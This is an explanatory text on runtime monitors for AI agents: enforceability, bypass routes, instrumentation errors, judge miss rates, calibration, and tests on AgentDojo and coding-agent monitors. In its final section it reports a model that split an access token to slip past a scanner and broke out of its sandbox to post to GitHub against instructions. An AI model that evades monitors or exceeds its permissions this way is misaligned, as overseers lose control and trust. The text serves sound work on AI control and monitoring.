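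A designer can run this check before deployment. If the rule is a deterministic finite-state machine, the designer only needs to look for a reachable legal state from which an action the monitor can observe but not block leads to a violation. Basin and colleagues show that the problem is PSPACE-complete for finite-state machines in general, so the check may take exponential time. If the rule includes time limits written in temporal logic, the check may need exponential memory. For machines with an unlimited stack, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a rule is enforceable.

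A monitor that can also produce actions can enforce some deadlines. Hublet and colleagues let their WhyEnf monitor cause some events, suppress others and only observe the rest, and give it a chance to act before every clock tick. It cannot stop time from passing, but it can delete a user's data before a thirty-day deadline expires. This works only if the monitor can cause the required action itself, so it cannot enforce a deadline for a seller's delivery.

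The car's rule has the same structure. The monitor can observe but not block contact with the obstacle, so it has to block the earlier command that would make contact unavoidable.

### Actions that never reach the monitor

A controllable action is still uncontrolled if it takes a route without a monitor. Since the 1970s, computer security has used the term "reference monitor" for a mechanism that checks every access to a protected resource. Such a mechanism has to meet four requirements, which apply equally to the assistant's monitor:

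- **The system cannot bypass it.** An assistant that can run programs might make a payment through the bank's website instead of the monitored transfer tool.
- **It checks every relevant action.** A monitor that checks single transfers but not standing orders does not enforce the spending cap.
- **The system cannot tamper with it.** If the running total is in a file that the assistant can edit, the cap depends on the assistant's good behaviour.
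- **People can verify it.** The mechanism has to be small and simple enough to analyse and test thoroughly.

The first two requirements together amount to complete mediation. According to Wan and colleagues, if mediation is incomplete and the planner can reach the actuator directly with probability p, the risk is at least p times the rate at which the planner chooses non-viable actions. They state this as a bound on violations, but strictly it covers only how often non-viable actions are carried out, and such actions do not always break the rule.

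For the assistant, a forbidden payment breaks the cap immediately, so the distinction does not matter. If one payment in 100 takes an unmonitored route, and one in 20 of those is forbidden, the probability of a violation is 0.0005 per payment. Over 1,000 independent payments, the probability of at least one violation is about 39%. Improving the monitor does not change this figure, but a planner that looks for the unmonitored route could raise it substantially.

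### Connecting the monitor to the system

A simple programming error can create a bypass. Hublet, Basin and colleagues, in *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement*, cite the 2022 theft of personal data on about a third of Australia's population from the telecommunications company Optus. Because of a coding error, an old interface to Optus's customer records did not call the company's access-control mechanism.

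Rules usually refer to abstract events, such as "use of personal data", while programs carry out concrete actions, such as reading a field in a database. The code that connects the two is called instrumentation. It intercepts an action, translates it into events and sends them to the monitor. It then translates the monitor's output back into actions for the system to carry out. A monitor that is sound for the events it receives can still fail to enforce the rule if the translation is wrong.

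Checking whether the translation is right requires a specification of which events each action stands for. In the Optus case, access through either the old or the new interface should have counted as "access to customer records". Hublet and colleagues call the instrumentation sound if the released actions, translated according to this specification, produce only events that the monitor has approved. They call it transparent if it reports only events that the specification supports, accepts every action, and releases the original action whenever the monitor leaves that action's events unchanged.

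A sound monitor with sound instrumentation provably makes the whole system obey the rule. The monitor has to keep the trace legal after every action, since a later action in a planned correction cannot help if the first one already breaks the rule. Conversely, if the instrumentation is unsound, a correct monitor provably fails for some rule and some system.

Exact translation is hard to check, but many rules allow errors in one direction. Under a rule that personal data may be used only with consent, a violation can be hidden if the code misses a use or a revocation, or reports a consent that was never given. An auditor can therefore check whether the code reports every use and every revocation, and whether every reported consent is real. Reporting a use that did not happen or missing a real consent cannot hide a violation, though it may cause false blocks.

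Hublet and colleagues turn these conditions into a checklist for an auditor. The auditor checks that the reports are accurate, that the system has code to carry out each correction the monitor may order, and that this code does what the order means. For example, the code for "delete the user's data" must actually delete the data.

A test of the method used Minitwitter, a 435-line program for posting short messages. The monitor enforced two rules: the program may use data for marketing only if the user has consented and has not revoked that consent, and it must delete a user's data within a minute of a request. Connecting the monitor took about 90 lines of code. When the monitor blocked a use of data, the program received an empty value instead. For requests that could be timed both with and without the monitor, response times were 46 to 66 milliseconds without it, and the monitor added at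 most 12 milliseconds.

The auditors read the code and had to check that every field with personal data reported its use and that the programmers had marked every marketing function as such. The published code nevertheless seems to contain a gap. It translates a click on "accept" into a consent, but it translates no click into a revocation, although the text says it does. With the code as printed, the monitor would continue to allow marketing after a user had withdrawn consent. The audit checked that the instrumentation observed the page with the revocation button, but this is not enough if the translation then drops the click. The version that Hublet and colleagues ran may have been complete.

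If a gap can survive in a small program, gaps will be harder to rule out in a larger one. The paper leaves large applications to future work. A language-model assistant adds another difficulty because an action such as an email must be translated into events according to its meaning, and fixed code may misjudge that meaning.

### Several monitors on separate channels

When a system can act through several channels, giving each its own monitor can fail to enforce a limit on their total. Suppose the assistant can spend money by bank transfer and by card, and each channel has a monitor that enforces the cap of 1,000 euros a month. Each monitor is sound for its own channel, but together they allow 2,000 euros a month.

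The designer could cap each channel at 500 euros. The total would then stay within 1,000 euros, but the monitors would not allow 700 euros in transfers even if the assistant had spent nothing by card. The monitors could instead share one running total, but they would have to check and update it in a single operation, which would in effect make them one monitor.

The problem goes beyond totals. Wan and colleagues prove their guarantee for a single monitor between the planner and the world. That monitor observes every action that takes effect, so it can compute which states are possible without a model of how the planner chooses. A monitor that cannot observe another channel must also account for any actions that channel's monitor may have released. Those actions depend on the other monitor's rules and observations, so changing one monitor can invalidate the safety argument for the other.

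In a car, separate monitors for braking and steering could each approve commands that are unsafe together, because both manoeuvres use the same grip between the tyres and the road. The braking monitor may find that the car can stop in time if it drives straight, and the steering monitor may find that it can turn safely if it does not brake. If the planner then proposes hard braking and a sharp turn in the same step, each monitor may approve its part even though the combination makes the car skid.

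Wan and colleagues say their risk calculation would have to be redone to cover several monitors. Each monitor's error rate would have to hold whatever the others do, even after someone changes the others' rules. Sending braking and steering commands as a pair to one monitor avoids this, because that monitor can check the combined action against a single model of the car.

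## Rules that only a fallible judge can apply

A monitor can enforce a spending cap exactly with a counter, but the rule "never send personal data to an unapproved recipient" requires judgment. The monitor can check the recipient against a list, but someone or something has to read the email to find out whether it contains personal data. For example, "Anna has moved her Tuesday appointment at the clinic" contains no number or keyword that marks it as private. The monitor therefore needs a judge, usually a classifier or a language model, that will sometimes be wrong.

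Ray's theorem on enforceable rules assumes that the judge's answers are always correct. Without that assumption, a monitor with perfect logic can still let violations through. The designer then has to ask how often this happens and how many harmless actions the monitor blocks to prevent it.

### The trade-off between misses and false blocks

A judge typically scores each proposal, and the monitor blocks any whose score reaches a threshold. The miss rate is the share of violating proposals that the monitor passes, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless proposals that it blocks.

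Suppose a judge gives emails one of three scores, with these frequencies:

| Score | Violating emails | Harmless emails |
|---|---|---|
| high | 70% | 5% |
| medium | 25% | 15% |
| low | 5% | 80% |

If the monitor blocks only high-scoring emails, it misses 30% of violations and blocks 5% of harmless emails. If it also blocks medium-scoring emails, it misses 5% of violations and blocks 20% of harmless emails. It can achieve rates in between by blocking all high-scoring emails and a random share of medium-scoring ones. For example, blocking a random 60% of the medium-scoring emails gives a miss rate of 15% and a false-block rate of 14%. The miss/false-block frontier is the lowest false-block rate that any rule can achieve at each miss rate.

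The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed in 1933 which rules lie on this frontier. A score's likelihood ratio is its frequency among violations divided by its frequency among harmless cases. Here the ratio is 14 for a high score, about 1.7 for a medium one and about 0.06 for a low one. The best rule blocks scores in descending order of this ratio until the miss rate is low enough, if necessary deciding at random whether to block each case with the last score.

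No other rule does better, because blocking medium scores adds 0.6 percentage points of false blocks for every percentage point of violations caught (15 divided by 25), while blocking low scores adds 16 (80 divided by 5). A rule that passes more medium-scoring emails and compensates by blocking low-scoring ones therefore blocks more harmless emails at the same miss rate. The argument applies to any information the monitor may have, so, as Ray notes, no ensemble or wrapper using the same information can get below the frontier.

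Violations sometimes get a low score in this example, so the monitor must block every email to avoid missing any. In general, a monitor that misses no violations can pass only proposals whose scores a violation never receives. The same trade-off limits the car's monitor when it cannot tell a wet road from a dry one.

Additional information can improve the frontier but never make it worse, since the best rule could ignore it. A particular judge may still fail to use it. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, the same instruction came from the user in one version and from an untrusted source, such as a tool's output, in the other. Only the user could authorise the action, so a judge that read only the call could do no better than chance.

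Three versions of the language model Qwen2.5 had the decisive information, the source of the instruction, but only the largest used it reliably. The version with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call the higher risk score in 116 of the 123 pairs. The version with 3 billion did so in only 15 and gave both calls the same score in the other 108. The version with 0.5 billion gave both calls the same score in every pair.

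### How misses add up

Misses add up over a long task in the same way as they do over retries within a single step. If a planner makes H violating proposals during an episode, and the judge misses each one independently with probability β, the probability of at least one miss is

1 − (1 − β)ᴴ.

If a judge misses each violation independently with a probability of 5%, the chance that it misses at least one of 20 violating proposals is 64%. To keep that chance below 5%, the miss rate would have to be about 0.26%.

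The probability of missing at least one violation is lower if violations are rare. It falls to about 10% if each of 20 proposals has a 10% chance of being a violation. As with retries, it is also lower if the judge's errors tend to coincide.

### Calibrating the threshold

Conformal calibration is a method for choosing a threshold that limits the miss rate even if nobody knows how good the judge is. Suppose a designer has 99 examples of violating emails and wants to miss at most 5% of future violations. The designer sorts the examples by the judge's scores and sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest. The monitor then blocks every email that scores at or above the threshold.

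If the next violating email comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses the email only if its score is among the five lowest, so the probability of a miss is 5%, or less if some scores are tied. With n examples and a target miss rate of τ, the threshold is the kth-lowest example score, where k is (n + 1)τ rounded down. This limit on the miss rate holds even with a poor judge, but the monitor then blocks many harmless emails because they also score above the threshold.

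To keep the total risk over an episode of H steps to at most δ, Ray sets the target at each step to δ/H. The probabilities of a miss at each step then add up to at most δ, so the chance of any miss in the episode is also at most δ, even if the judge's errors are not independent. For example, a total risk of 5% over 20 steps gives a target of 0.25% per step.

A target miss rate of 5% requires at least 19 examples of violations, and a target of 0.25% requires at least 399. With fewer examples, (n + 1)τ is less than 1, where n is the number of examples and τ is the target, and no example's score is low enough to serve as the threshold. The monitor then has to block everything, which satisfies the guarantee because the guarantee limits only misses.

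A designer with recordings of complete episodes can calibrate on those instead. Each episode counts as one example, which the monitor fails if it misses any violation. The designer doesn't have to divide the risk by the number of steps, so 19 episodes can be enough for a total risk of 5%.

Both versions require the examples and the future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as if they were all random draws from one pile. A new email tool or planner can break this assumption by producing kinds of violations that the examples did not include. Text altered to mislead the judge can also raise the miss rate above its calibrated level. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all the sets of examples the designer might have collected, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold with a higher miss rate.

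### Tests of 23 judges

Ray tested these ideas on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works with simulated email, banking, travel and messaging tools while attackers try to misdirect it. The benchmark supplied 132 instructions, made up of 97 ordinary user requests and 35 attacker goals. The 23 judges included open and commercial language models and models built specifically as safety filters. They read only the instructions, not the resulting tool calls or what had happened before them.

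Ray measured each judge by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen attack goal a higher risk score than a randomly chosen user request, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives an AUC of .5, and perfect separation gives 1. The judges' AUCs ranged from .660 to .858, and larger models were not consistently better. With only 35 attack goals, however, the test could typically detect only differences of about .10 or more between judges.

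Judges with similar AUCs can have quite different miss rates when false blocks must be rare, so a good AUC does not guarantee a good result at the threshold a designer needs. A filter's purpose also matters. Llama Guard 3, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, caught 85% of the violations in a separate set of 60 tool calls that Ray compiled, with a false-block rate of 9%. On AgentDojo, it caught 54%, with a false-block rate of 10%.

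When Ray calibrated the judges for a miss rate of at most 5%, every judge had to block every request because the calibration sample was too small. Ray used half of the 35 attack goals to set the threshold and the other half to test it, which left 17 or 18 for calibration. With 18 examples, (18 + 1) × 0.05 is 0.95, which rounds down to 0, so even a perfect judge would have had to block everything. Ray's appendix gives the same explanation.

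At a target of 10%, the calculation gives k = 1, so the threshold is the score of the lowest-scoring attack goal in the calibration half. Gemma-2-9B, a judge with an AUC of .813, missed 1.0% of the attack goals but blocked 78.0% of the user requests. The 78.0% is some evidence about the judge, although a single unusual attack goal can determine the threshold in so small a sample. At a target of 20%, the judge missed 13.8% of the attack goals, but the uncertainty extended to 26.4%, so the data do not confirm that it met the target.

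Ray tried four miss-rate targets for each of the 23 judges, making 92 combinations. In 24 the monitor blocked everything, and in 26 the data confirmed that the miss rate was within the target. In the other 42 the observed miss rate was within the target, but there was too much uncertainty to confirm that the true rate was.

Calibration does not always cause this many false blocks. On Ray's own 60 tool calls, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge met the 10% target with a miss rate of 6.4% and a false-block rate of 3%. The 0.5-billion-parameter version, which scored little better than chance, could meet the target only by blocking everything. These calls may have been easier to classify than the AgentDojo instructions because they showed what the agent was about to do.

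### When a veto changes the next proposal

The frontier and the calibration both assume a fixed stream of proposals. In practice, a planner may respond to a veto by giving up, finding a harmless alternative or trying another violation. The monitor's performance depends on this response, which tests without the monitor cannot show.

Ray proves this with two systems that differ only in how they respond to a veto. Suppose assistants A and B each make two proposals, and the judge gives every proposal the same score. Each assistant's first proposal has a 20% chance of being a violation. If the monitor passes it, the second is always harmless. If the monitor blocks it, A's second proposal is still harmless, but B's is a violation half the time.

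Without a monitor, the records of the two assistants look the same, and the judge has the same error rates for both. To prevent every violation, the monitor has to block each assistant's first proposal. It can then pass A's second proposal, but it also has to block B's. On average, it blocks 0.8 harmless proposals per episode for A and 1.3 for B. A designer cannot tell which of these averages to expect from unmonitored episodes alone, no matter how many they collect.

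A designer who knows how the planner responds to a veto can use that knowledge to block fewer harmless proposals. In another of Ray's examples, the judge gives 40% of first proposals a high score and the rest a low one. After a veto, the planner makes a second proposal, which always gets a low score. This second proposal is a violation in 60% of cases if the first had a high score, but in only 2% if the first had a low one. A monitor that stores the first score can block the risky retries and pass most of the others. With total risk limited to 5%, the best such monitor blocks an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per episode, compared with 0.86 for the best monitor that uses only the current score and the step number.

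Nobody has such a model for real planners, so the monitor has to run with the planner in the loop. Ray did this with an agent based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, in 949 AgentDojo episodes per condition. Every episode contained a prompt injection attack, in which text that the agent reads while working, such as an email, contains the attacker's instructions. The monitor scored each tool call before it ran and dropped calls whose scores reached the threshold.

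| Monitor | Tool calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| lighter (7-billion judge, threshold 0.7) | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| stricter (3-billion judge, threshold 0.5) | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

Only the lighter monitor's result could be due to chance. The stricter monitor's drawback is clearest in the 560 office-work episodes, where no attack succeeded even without a monitor. It still blocked 85% of the calls there, and the share of completed tasks fell from 26.4% to 16.3%.

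A monitor that blocks 78% of calls will stop many attacks even if it picks the calls at random. If each attack depended on a single call and the agent did not try again, randomly blocking the same share of calls in each group of tasks would have left about 14 of the 45 attacks. The stricter monitor left 4, so the judge contributed something, but much of the reduction would have come from blocking so many calls.

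*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) compares a monitor with stopping tasks at random. The monitor looks for wrong answers, not safety violations. It makes no calls to a language model and stops a task after, for example, a second tool error. With three open models, it stopped between 13% and 55% of tasks but picked out wrong answers no better than random stopping. The share of wrong answers still fell by 4 to 24 percentage points because the agent gave fewer answers. A fall in failures is therefore weak evidence that a monitor works unless one also knows how much it blocked.

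To test whether vetoes changed what the agent did next, Ray reran the 389 episodes from the task groups in which some attacks had succeeded, and compared the outcomes episode by episode. Thirty-four attacks succeeded only without the stricter monitor, and 5 succeeded only with it. For the lighter monitor, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray regards the attacks that succeeded only with a monitor as proof that vetoes did change the agent's next actions.

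Some of them may be due to chance. Without a monitor, 45 attacks succeeded in these episodes in the original run but only 38 in the rerun, so at least seven outcomes changed without any veto. Comparing two unmonitored runs episode by episode would show how many of the 5 and the 22 to attribute to the monitor.

Feedback also affects the calibration guarantee. If the designer collected the calibration examples without a monitor, those examples may not resemble the violations that the planner proposes after a veto, in which case the two are not exchangeable.

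### Monitors for coding agents

Developers now rely on such judges for agents that write code and run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that replaces the user's approval in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Fixed rules allow actions that could do little harm, such as reading files. A language model judges the rest before they run. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, erring on the side of blocking, then takes longer to reason about the actions it flagged.

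| | False blocks (10,000 real tool calls) | Misses (52 real overeager actions) | Misses (1,000 synthetic data thefts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The judge missed 17% of 52 overeager actions, which are actions that go beyond what the user authorised, such as deleting branches on a shared server after a request to "clean up old branches". With so few actions tested, the true miss rate could be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. The judge's slower stage can only release actions that its fast stage has flagged, so it reduces false blocks but cannot reduce misses.

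The judge reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic found that adding these made the judge worse at recognising overeager actions, even though the best possible rule would do at least as well with more information. Leaving out the user's messages as well produced the fewest misses, but the monitor then blocked actions users had clearly asked for. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

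After a veto, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer way to do the task. This makes false blocks tolerable. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 harmless calls has a 55% chance of at least one false block if the errors are independent, so ending the session after every veto would be impractical. After three vetoes in a row or 20 in total, the system asks the user or, if no user is present, stops. With this limit, fewer misses accumulate, but some still can. If the agent proposed three overeager actions in a row, and the judge missed each independently with a probability of 17%, at least one would get through 43% of the time.

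A later announcement, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), compares the monitor with the human approval it replaces. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment and replaced one approval request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 14%, while the monitor blocked 937, or 89%. The testers also became less careful, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

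The comparison is good evidence that approving every command by hand is a weak safeguard, though people may take more care with their own code than in a paid test. The comparison gives no figure for false blocks. In a separate test, the monitor faced synthetic attacks supplied by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety. After Anthropic improved the monitor in response, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

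In a third test, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with the monitor on. This is the weakest evidence of the monitor's effect, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average even with the monitor and the approval requests both turned off.

OpenAI has a similar system for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies actions that cross the boundary of the sandbox, the restricted environment in which Codex normally works. The reviewer decides before the action runs, according to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*. After a denial, Codex must find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user.

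OpenAI reports that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than with manual approval, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it checks. These figures show that the system rarely interrupts people. They don't measure the reviewer's miss rate or false-block rate, and a reviewer that approved every action would improve both figures.

### Exact rules with a fallible translation

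Designers can try to avoid a language-model judge by writing the rule in formal logic. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested five general rules, each requiring an earlier approval for one type of risky action: taking destructive actions, removing protections, making payments, sending data out or changing device settings. A standard monitoring tool evaluated these rules exactly, but fixed keyword patterns determined which tool calls belonged to each type and which counted as approvals.

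In a replay of recorded AgentDojo runs of an agent based on GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks, but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule flagged something before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it flagged that call itself. A monitor that checks calls before they run could have intervened in both cases.

The rules were meant to take the history into account, but the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so every action of a risky type counted as a violation. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have given the same results. This was most obvious in the banking tasks, where attackers and ordinary users both transfer money. There the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. In the travel tasks, they flagged 16.5% and 11.1%.

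The keywords also caused errors. One pattern for approvals, "ack", matched parts of unrelated tool names. This and a similar mistake were faults in the instrumentation rather than the logic, and correcting them raised the detection rate from 61.6% to 70.1%.

Because these are replays of finished runs, they cannot show how an agent would have responded to a veto. Kekatos and colleagues leave that to future work and describe the false-alarm rate as too high for blocking actions, though acceptable for selecting runs for human review. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) argues for comparing monitors by their decisions on individual actions as well as by whether the system completes its tasks. When an agent can respond to vetoes, designers need both kinds of result from runs in which the monitor was active.

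### Judging a whole sequence of actions

A judge that checks one action at a time can also miss a violation made up of steps that are each acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports such cases from internal use of a model that works on tasks for hours or days. In one case, a scanner blocked an action because it contained an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later, so the scanner did not encounter the complete token again.

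In another case, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but its benchmark called for a submission on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then made the submission. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting round a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI does not say whether each action waits for the monitor's review. If actions do not wait, the monitor can stop a harmful sequence partway through. However, like any monitor that runs in parallel with release, it cannot reliably prevent a violation that a single action completes, such as the submission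 to GitHub.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low-severity. The model did not necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, and OpenAI gives no miss rate or false-block rate. It describes the first version as deliberately conservative and says it has since been adjusting the system to interrupt users less often without weakening the protection.
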